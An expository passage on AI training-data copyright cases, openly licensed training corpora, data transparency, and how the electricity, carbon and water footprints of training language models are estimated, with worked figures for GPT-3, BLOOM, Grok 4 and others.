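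A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the deal final approval on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Some authors objected that the amount was too small or that the deal wrongly excluded some copyright owners, but Martínez-Olguín overruled them. Other authors opted out and are suing separately. The judge gave the lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they wanted.

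Anthropic paid the $3,000 for piracy. Alsup had already allowed the training, so the figure isn't the going rate for training on a book, though people sometimes cite it that way. Under the same ruling, a developer can buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it without paying more. The settlement covers far fewer books than the seven million files, partly because many were duplicates and partly because a book qualified only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. The registration requirement favours established American publishers over foreign and self-published authors.

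Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, and reached the same result by nearly opposite reasoning. The two judges disagreed about "market dilution", the theory that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never copies a sentence from theirs. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write. Chhabria replied that a schoolchild cannot produce endless competing books, and thought that training without permission would often be illegal. But Meta won because the authors suing it had produced almost no evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarises the decision as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering".

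Chhabria's worry about market dilution would be hard to prove. A court would need evidence that machine-written books are reducing particular human authors' sales, and that training on those authors' books, rather than on text in general, is the cause. A writer of quick genre novels might be able to provide this. Most websites, including the designer's, have hardly any market to dilute.

The Third Circuit, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had trained a search engine on headnotes (summaries of legal points) from Thomson Reuters' rival service, Westlaw. In February 2025 a trial court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, as ABA Journal reported. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters'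 Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

Ross had used Westlaw's material to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its product found existing court opinions for users without writing anything new. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in those cases, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group of copyright owners, Madigan (2026) thinks that chatbot makers have reason to be nervous. The Authors Alliance, a writers' group, criticises the court in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) for protecting the headnotes at all and for doing "a disservice to fair use".

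The largest pending case is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, in which news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. The court had not ruled on fair use by the start of November 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI's supporters include the US government, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several library associations. The Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that developers copy works to analyse them, and that nobody reads or distributes those copies. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the news organisations reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

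The Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither party. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A reader who gets today's article from a chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper's site, and lost visits are easier to trace than any loss from training years earlier.

Song lyrics test the boundary between learning from a text and repeating it. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over lyrics it used to train Claude. At an October 2026 hearing, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by the model might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, the judge called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained of getting no clear answer about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't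 Get An Answer'*). In November a judge dismissed a separate set of claims covering more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint and try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

### European cases

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy text they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, a practice called text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For online text, the reservation should be machine-readable. A refusal in robots.txt may therefore have legal force in the EU that it lacks in the United States.

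In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in chatbot answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training. He wrote that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training was not an "online use" covered by press publishers' rights (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

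*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discussed training anyway, in case the court disagreed. Szpunar concluded that training involves copying protected works but does not conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice their owners. That reasoning favours applying the text-mining exception to training. Szpunar was tougher on answers that draw on freshly retrieved articles. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explained that Google could infringe publishers' rights if an answer let readers skip the article or if its system got past a paywall, though facts remain free for anyone to use. The opinion does not bind the court.

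National courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them, and the court held that the text-mining exception did not cover such copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image generator which doesn't store pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The disagreement is partly factual, since researchers can measure how much text a given model will repeat word for word.

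So far, courts have been more lenient towards training than Bender's phrase "data theft" suggests, and stricter about piracy and about answers that replace the source. But a court can find a use legal even if the writer never agreed to it, so a fair use ruling will not change the mind of someone who objects to training on principle. Nor does it settle whether developers ought to ask first, which depends in part on how much they would lose by asking.

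### Training without unlicensed text

OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee in late 2023 that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. Even if true, this doesn't establish that developers need to use text without permission, since most openly licensed text is also under copyright. Developers need to show that they can't manage with text whose owners have given permission or whose copyright has expired.

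*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. The researchers used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models averaged 54.7 and 57.4 respectively across eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, ahead of comparable models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

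Two of the tests show where Comma is strong and weak. MMLU consists of exam questions from 57 subjects, while in HellaSwag the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene or set of instructions. The scores for Meta's models come from Meta's own papers, so the testing conditions may differ slightly.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
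| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 76.1 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 77.2 |

Comma does better on exam questions and much worse on questions about everyday life. This is roughly what one would expect from its sources, since scientists and governments often publish under open licences, but few people put one on a blog post about fixing a bicycle. Many public domain books are also about a century old, so a corpus that relied on them heavily would raise Bender and colleagues' concern about locking old attitudes into a model.

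A smaller experiment compared the datasets by training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on each. Comma's data produced a better model overall than the Pile or earlier openly licensed collections, although the Pile's model scored higher on two individual tests. Comma's model nearly matched the one trained on OSCAR, a corpus of ordinary crawled web text. Quality evidently depends on which licensed sources are chosen and how they are filtered, not only on how much of the text is licensed.

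These results refute the claim for models of this size but don't settle it for the largest ones. Eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens before filtering, at four bytes a token, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion in 2024. A developer could repeat the text or add synthetic text, but repetition brings diminishing returns, and most models that could write the synthetic text were trained on unlicensed pages. Nobody has published a frontier model trained only on permitted text, so it is unknown how much performance such a model would lose.

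A less demanding policy would be to train on ordinary web text but leave out every site that refuses crawling in its robots.txt file. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without such sites. Respecting the refusals in place by January 2025 made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers reduced performance in specialised areas such as biomedicine. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, followed this policy and also applied current refusals to older crawls. On this evidence, honouring robots.txt reduces a model's performance fairly little, at least at small scale, and the argument that progress depends on ignoring it is weak.

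### Who publishes their training data

Such experiments are possible because some developers publish their training data. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI releases the data for its OLMo models, Hugging Face has published FineWeb, and NVIDIA has published much of the data behind its Nemotron models. The Common Pile is also public. In 2025 the Allen Institute added OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training data within seconds to find word-for-word matches with a model's answer.

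Developers have reduced what Bender and colleagues called documentation debt for these corpora. Anyone can check whether a website is in them, count its pages or search for a sentence, and even corpora far larger than GPT-3's have proved searchable after they were built. But a search tool finds only what the user thinks to look for, and it can't show whether the person who put an open licence on a page had the right to do so.

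The companies with the most popular chatbots have become less open about their training data. OpenAI published GPT-3's mixture of sources in 2020, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 didn't explain how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Meta listed the sources for its first LLaMA model but described those for Llama 2 only as a new mix of publicly available data. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14.

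Companies keep their training data secret partly because of competition, since the choice of data is one of the main things that distinguish one company's model from another's. They also do it to reduce legal risk. The Pile's makers documented Books3 openly, which helped a Danish anti-piracy group get it taken down in 2023 and helped authors work out which companies had trained on it. A developer who had kept no records would have been much harder to sue. As long as documentation carries this risk, it will come voluntarily mostly from developers who have little to hide or little money to lose.

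The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they need not name every small site in it. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles, and it has few ways of finding any without access to the training data.

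## How the energy and carbon of a training run are calculated

Outsiders know little about the text behind the leading chatbots, but they can often make a rough estimate of the electricity. The calculation takes two lines:

energy = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. The power figure for each chip should include its share of the power used by the memory, fans, network equipment and ordinary processors around it. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.10 means cooling and electrical losses add 10% to the computing equipment's electricity use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Researchers express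 it in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

A developer can look up or measure all of these numbers, while outsiders usually have to guess at least one. Power is easy to get wrong because chip makers publish a maximum. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) compared that maximum with the power used in real training runs. Google's TPU v3 chip had a maximum of 450 watts but averaged 283, including the equipment around it. NVIDIA's V100 had a maximum of 300 watts and averaged 325 on the same basis. PUE varies less. The American average was 1.59 in 2020, and the figure for Google's data centre in Iowa was 1.11.

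### Whose electricity counts

Carbon intensity depends on the accounting method as well as geography. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has paid for, so a contract with a wind farm can lower the figure. Companies usually claim this electricity through renewable energy certificates, each standing for one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. Patterson and colleagues explain that, under the usual rules, a company can use fossil-fuel electricity in Georgia in July and cancel it out with clean electricity from Montana in November.

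The choice between the location-based and market-based methods can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, emitted 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one.

Google uses a stricter version, which counts clean electricity only if the company bought it on the same grid for the same hour. In December 2020 this lowered the figure for the Iowa data centre from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kilowatt-hour. The case for counting such purchases is that long contracts help wind and solar farms get built. But a certificate reduces emissions only if the clean electricity would not have been generated without it, which is hard to prove. Location-based figures are safer for comparing training runs because they don't depend on the company's clean electricity purchases.

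The carbon intensity of the grid can change which of two models has the higher training emissions. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) compares BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained in France, with Meta's own OPT, a model of about the same size. Training BLOOM took a third more electricity, but its grid emitted 0.057 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.231 kg for OPT's. By Meta's formula, BLOOM emitted about 27 tonnes and OPT 82. At the American average of 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour, BLOOM would have emitted about 180 tonnes and OPT about 137.

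### GPT-3, step by step

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the total arithmetic in the training run, 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The company later told Patterson's team that each V100 had managed 24.6 trillion operations a second and drawn 330 watts, in a Microsoft data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The rest follows:

GPU-hours = 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 24.6 trillion per second ÷ 3,600 = 3.546 million

energy = 3.546 million hours × 0.33 kW × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

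emissions = 1,287 MWh × 0.429 tonnes per MWh = 552 tonnes

The number of chips doesn't affect the energy estimate, since 10,000 chips running for two weeks use as much electricity as 1,000 running for twenty weeks. The estimate does depend heavily on the chips' actual speed. GPT-3's training ran at about a fifth of the V100's advertised peak of 125 trillion operations a second, so assuming the peak speed would have produced an energy estimate about a fifth as large.

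The weakest input is the last one, the carbon intensity of the electricity. OpenAI measured the chips' speed and power, but Patterson's team didn't know the electricity mix at that data centre and used the American average. The same run would have emitted about 73 tonnes, rather than 552, on the French electricity used to train BLOOM. A full passenger jet emits about 552 tonnes on three round trips between San Francisco and New York.

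### The estimate of five cars

Before 2021, the most quoted figure was 284 tonnes of CO2e, which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power that the chips drew, and estimated the total energy use from the training times that the models' developers had published. They estimated that training the larger version of the original transformer once emitted 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2e.

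A separate line of Strubell's table put the emissions of a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of network designs to find a better one, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes). Google had run this search to improve on the transformer. The same table put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, so the search emitted about as much as five cars. Journalists then attributed the figure to training a single model, which overstated the emissions by a factor of more than 3,000 even on Strubell's own numbers.

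The 284 tonnes was also far too high for the search. Patterson's co-authors included the Google researchers who had carried it out, and they put its real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The causes multiply together:

| Correction | Factor | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 t |
| Google tested designs on a smaller network | ÷ 2.3 | 122 t |
| It processed less text at each training step | ÷ 8 | 15 t |
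| Its own chips did more work per unit of energy | ÷ 3.3 | 4.6 t |
| Its data centre had a PUE of 1.10, not 1.58 | ÷ 1.4 | 3.2 t |

Most of the error in the Strubell team's estimate came from misunderstanding how the search worked. They assumed that every trial ran at full scale, but Google's researchers had saved money by trying designs at small scale and enlarging only the best. Patterson and colleagues concede that these details were scattered around Google's original paper. Most of them are Google employees correcting a figure that embarrassed the company, but outsiders can check the small-scale trials in that paper. Only the remaining factor of about five in the correction depends on Google's internal measurements.

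In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) list Bender and colleagues' paper among the research papers that also repeated the faulty estimates. Some other researchers mistook the figures for the search for those for training the model it found. That training actually took 120 chip-hours, cost about $40 and emitted 2.4 kg. A search can also save more emissions than it produces. Google used the new design to train a chatbot called Meena and saved 48.5 tonnes, about fifteen times what the search had emitted.

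Much of Strubell and colleagues' argument still holds. They also examined the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analysing sentences. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours, but developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days and about 240,000 GPU-hours, some 2,000 times as much. Nobody has disputed those logs. Patterson's team endorsed Strubell and colleagues' requests that researchers publish their training time and value efficiency. Within about a year of the 284-tonne estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a single ordinary run that emitted nearly twice as much. Bender and colleagues' claim that costs grow with model size does not depend on the architecture search estimate.

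### Idle machines and manufacturing

The two formulas leave out some of the hardware's emissions. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the French-trained model, gives 433 MWh and 25 tonnes for the final training run. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, looked at the same run more broadly and roughly doubled the total:

| Source of emissions | Tonnes CO2e | Share |
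|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computation itself | 24.7 | 49% |
| Idle power | 14.6 | 29% |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 11.2 | 22% |
| Total | 50.5 | 100% |

Idle power is what a supercomputer's machines, network and storage draw just by being switched on. Training BLOOM required it, but measuring only the extra power drawn during a job leaves it out.

Emissions from manufacturing equipment are called embodied emissions, and each training run should carry a share of them in proportion to how much of the equipment's life it uses. Luccioni's team assumed that making a GPU emits 150 kg of CO2e and making the server that holds eight of them emits 2,500 kg. They spread these emissions over six years, assuming the machines were in use 85% of the time. BLOOM's 1.08 million GPU-hours therefore account for 3.6 tonnes of CO2e from making GPUs and 7.6 tonnes from making servers. The inputs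 were rough because NVIDIA had not published a figure for the GPU's embodied emissions.

Manufacturing accounts for a large share of BLOOM's emissions partly because French electricity is low-carbon. On the average American grid, emissions from electricity would have been nearly seven times as high, and manufacturing would have made up only about 4% of the total.

BLOOM's developers also measured emissions after training. Running the model for users on 16 GPUs emitted about 20 kg a day. At that rate, matching the 25 tonnes from the final training run would have taken more than three years. A popular chatbot needs far more GPUs and would reach that total much sooner.

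### Why two estimates for Grok 4 differ

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the emissions from training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, at 72,816 tonnes. The research group Epoch AI puts them at about 150,000 tonnes, from 310 GWh of electricity.

Epoch multiplies 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts. It then multiplies by 2.03 for the servers' other components and the network, by 0.75 because chips average about three quarters of their maximum power during training, and by 1.2 for PUE. For carbon intensity, it uses 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour, a figure for natural gas, because on-site gas turbines seem to have supplied most of the power for xAI's data centre in Memphis.

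Stanford HAI gives no working beside its figure, but a simpler calculation reproduces it almost exactly. The right-hand column of this table is a reconstruction:

| Input | Epoch AI | Inputs that fit Stanford HAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Maximum power per chip | 700 W | 700 W |
| Other hardware | × 2.03 | left out |
| Average power as a share of maximum | × 0.75 | left out |
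| PUE | × 1.2 | left out |
| Energy | about 310 GWh | 172 GWh |
| Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.49 | 0.423 |
| Emissions | about 150,000 t | about 72,800 t |

The 0.423 figure is an American average that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 2018. Other inputs could give the same total, so the match might be a coincidence, but the figure for Llama 3.1 405B fits the same pattern. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours at 700 watts for that model. Its 8,930 tonnes, which Stanford HAI also uses, works out at 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour with almost nothing added for servers or cooling.

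If the reconstruction is right, the power factors raise Epoch's estimate by a factor of 1.8, and dirtier electricity raises it by another factor of 1.2. Epoch's method is better on both counts, because training needs servers and cooling as well as chips, and a national average is a poor guide to a site that makes its own electricity from gas. Epoch's figure of 0.49 may be a little low, since it is a typical life-cycle figure for a large, efficient gas plant, and small mobile turbines tend to burn more fuel for the same output.

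Both estimates are uncertain because they seem to depend on the same figure of 246 million hours. Epoch AI estimated this figure from what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's public statements, which it describes as "often vague". If xAI used half or twice as many hours, both estimates would be off by the same factor, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Other models' figures vary just as much:

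| Model | Year | Stanford HAI (tonnes) | Another estimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 588 | 552 (Patterson and colleagues) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184 | about 15,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 | |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2024 | 597 | |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 59,200 | |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 | about 150,000 (Epoch AI) |

The higher GPT-4 estimate comes from *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which infers missing inputs for many models. The study tested its method against published figures, and most of its estimates were close. Its estimate for BLOOM, however, was 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong training location and electricity supply. Estimates for GPT-3, for which OpenAI provided measurements, agree within 7%, while those for GPT-4, for which it disclosed no such data, differ threefold.

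A factor of two or three matters when comparing companies, but it matters less for the overall trend, because by either estimate training Grok 4 emitted more than a hundred times as much carbon as training GPT-3. Epoch's figure equals the yearly footprint of nearly 11,000 Americans.

### What the final run leaves out

These estimates all cover training one finished model. Before that, developers run smaller experiments to choose the design and the mixture of text, and some runs crash or give poor results. BLOOM's final run caused only 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing. The OPT team estimated that its total emissions were about twice those of the final run.

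The most careful accounting is *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison et al., 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of OLMo. It covers a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Hardware manufacturing, development and the final training runs together produced 493 tonnes of carbon emissions. Development emitted about half as much as the final runs, or a third of the two combined. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites the same work as putting development at half the total or more, which looks like a misreading. The institute also recorded power draw swinging between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum during training, so an estimate based on a single reading could be badly off.

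These ratios are far below the 2,000 in Strubell's logs. Strubell's team could retrain a small model thousands of times, whereas a developer whose final run takes months has to experiment on smaller ones. Experiments are still a large expense at the leading companies. In a 2025 analysis, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took only a minority of this. If so, counting only the final runs of released models would miss most of the electricity OpenAI used to develop them.

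Some models are never released. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models that all had better pretraining results than its other models of the time, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the company's figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Another gap is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and a program rewards the good ones. It can make models with similar pretraining results differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's general index of capability. An estimate that counted only pretraining could give all three the same footprint.

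An operation in reinforcement learning probably also uses more energy than one in pretraining, because a chip generating text has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. According to Patterson and colleagues, a fetch from main memory takes about 6,000 times the energy of a simple arithmetic operation. Counting operations alone therefore tends to underestimate the energy used in reinforcement learning.

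When one pretraining run leads to a chatbot, a coding model and several smaller versions, it is unclear how much of the run's energy and carbon to attribute to each. Attributing the full run to every model counts it several times, while attributing it to none makes the later models' footprints look close to zero. Developers who release their models for others to adapt can claim some credit for avoiding further training. Meta made this argument for LLaMA, hoping that the release would prevent future emissions because "the training is already done".

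The French company Mistral went further and published a life-cycle assessment in July 2025, commissioned with the French environment agency ADEME. For its model Large 2, it reported 20,400 tonnes of CO2e up to January 2025, covering training and "18 months of usage". Training and inference together accounted for 85.5% of this, and the rest came mostly from hardware and buildings. Mistral had released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the 18 months must include a good deal of development. The total is more than twice Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, although Large 2 has less than a third of the parameters. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each company counted. Mistral did not report training and use separately, so its training run cannot be compared with those of other companies.

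### Anthropic's disclosure

The leading American companies have published even less, so a statement from Anthropic on 4 December 2026 was unusual. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. These models included some of the most capable of their time. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's computing had typically been too high.

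Turning 10²⁶ operations into electricity takes some assumptions. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision most developers have used for training, and 40% of that is a reasonable guess for a well-run job. With Epoch's power factors for Grok 4, the calculation is:

GPU-hours = 10²⁶ ÷ (989 trillion × 0.40) ÷ 3,600 = 70 million

energy = 70 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 0.75 × 1.2 = 90 GWh

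At the American average of 0.385 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, using 90 GWh would emit about 35,000 tonnes. If the chips reached only 30% of their peak speed, the energy would rise to 120 GWh. If Anthropic used lower-precision arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, the energy could fall to 45 GWh. Newer chips would also reduce it. At GPT-3's efficiency in 2020, the same number of operations would have taken 410 GWh.

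So most of the year's Claude models probably each took less than a third of the electricity to train that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. That is still up to 70 times as much as GPT-3 used.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic had confirmed that the count includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov also cut an earlier estimate of the computing for the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100 chips' worth to 25,000, which gives some idea of how far off informed outsiders had been.

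Other companies' models may well need more computing. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though Anthropic can't see their data. The limit also applies to a single training run. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that computing is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A fuller account would show how a company divides its computing among these uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report this division, and gives a first snapshot of Anthropic's own.

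### The forecast that emissions would shrink

Patterson's team predicted in 2022 that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade if everyone in the field used efficient model designs, chips built for machine learning, cloud data centres, and sites with clean electricity.

There is good evidence that more efficient training and cleaner electricity reduce emissions. By 2021, matching the quality of the 2017 transformer took 83 times less energy and emitted 747 times less carbon than it had in 2017. Google's language model GLaM outperformed GPT-3 after a training run that used 2.8 times less energy. Google trained GLaM in Oklahoma on electricity about five times cleaner than that used for GPT-3, so the run emitted 14 times less carbon.

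Their evidence about total energy use was weaker. Machine learning used between 10% and 15% of Google's electricity in one sampled week of each year from 2019 to 2021, and they took this stable share as a sign that machine learning's energy use was not "skyrocketing". But Google's total consumption rose by about a quarter, from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so a steady share of it would have risen by about a quarter too.

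For a while, the data were mixed on whether training emissions were rising. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, found no consistent rise within each type of task, and emissions for machine translation had peaked in 2019. However, the survey covered machine learning in general, where most models are small.

Growth in the largest language models has since outweighed the savings in energy and carbon. Leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as they did a decade ago, according to Stanford HAI, but developers have increased the amount of computation faster. Epoch estimates that the electricity used for one training run rose about 240-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. More carbon-intensive electricity accounts for only a little of the rise in emissions. If xAI had trained Grok 4 on electricity as clean as Google used for GLaM, the run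 would still have emitted about 27,000 tonnes, roughly 50 times as much as GPT-3's.

The forecast covered all training, and nobody has measured that total. It seems unlikely to have levelled off, though, because the two Grok models of 2025 account for 132,000 tonnes in Stanford HAI's list, more than six times as much as the other eleven models combined. In fairness, xAI ignored the advice about clean electricity that accompanied the forecast, and the decade has three years left. But a forecast that depends on everyone following best practice is fragile, especially when efficiency makes larger models cheaper to train. Patterson and colleagues raised that possibility in a footnote to the 2021 paper and judged it a better risk than continuing with inefficient models.

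Anthropic's disclosure is the best recent evidence in their favour. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, because better algorithms now contribute more than extra computing. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model whose carbon footprint Stanford HAI estimates at 597 tonnes, also suggests that a strong model need not have a footprint like Grok's. Nesov, however, guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Even if the largest runs stop growing, total electricity use for training could keep rising, since companies can use what they save for more experiments and more reinforcement learning.

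## Water, hardware and AI's total electricity use

The formulas for a training run leave out the water evaporated for cooling, chip manufacturing, and the model's use after training.

### Water at the data centre and at the power station

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water in cooling towers. Coal, gas and nuclear power stations also need water to cool the steam that drives their turbines, so a data centre without cooling towers can still have a large water footprint through the electricity it uses.

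Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. A nuclear plant on a river can withdraw more than 100 litres per kilowatt-hour and return all but a litre or two, so treating withdrawal as consumption can greatly overstate the loss.

Most of the public argument goes back to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), by Pengfei Li, Jianyi Yang, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren. They add up consumption in both places:

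water = server energy × (on-site litres per kWh + PUE × power-station litres per kWh)

For GPT-3's training they used 1,287 MWh and American averages of 0.55 litres on site, 3.14 litres at the power station and a PUE of 1.17:

on site = 1,287,000 kWh × 0.55 = 0.7 million litres

power stations = 1,287,000 kWh × 1.17 × 3.14 = 4.7 million litres

The total of 5.4 million litres would fill about two Olympic swimming pools. The figure is slightly too high because the 1,287 MWh already included a PUE of 1.10, and the formula adds that overhead again.

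Their more famous estimate was that GPT-3 consumes half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers. They assumed 4 watt-hours per answer, which means 17 millilitres at the average American water use per watt-hour. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren, estimated that GPT-4 uses 519 millilitres to write a 100-word email, assuming the email took about 140 watt-hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours and 0.32 millilitres, and Google has given 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres for the median text prompt to its Gemini models.

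Google's water figure leaves out the water used by power stations, and Ren criticised the company for comparing it with totals that include that water. At Li's American average, 0.24 watt-hours would add about 0.75 millilitres, for a total of roughly 1 millilitre per prompt, or 500 prompts to a half-litre bottle. Google's figure is therefore too low by a factor of about four. The original bottle estimate is much too high for an ordinary prompt today, mainly because it assumes 4 watt-hours. Mistral's life-cycle assessment gives 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer. It includes hardware manufacturing, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

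The highest estimate of water use in Li's study was for Washington State, which gets much of its electricity from dams, because the method counts evaporation from reservoirs as water used to generate electricity. The electricity that is cleanest for the climate can therefore appear to use the most water. Many dams also serve irrigation and flood control, though, and some of the water would have left the river even without them.

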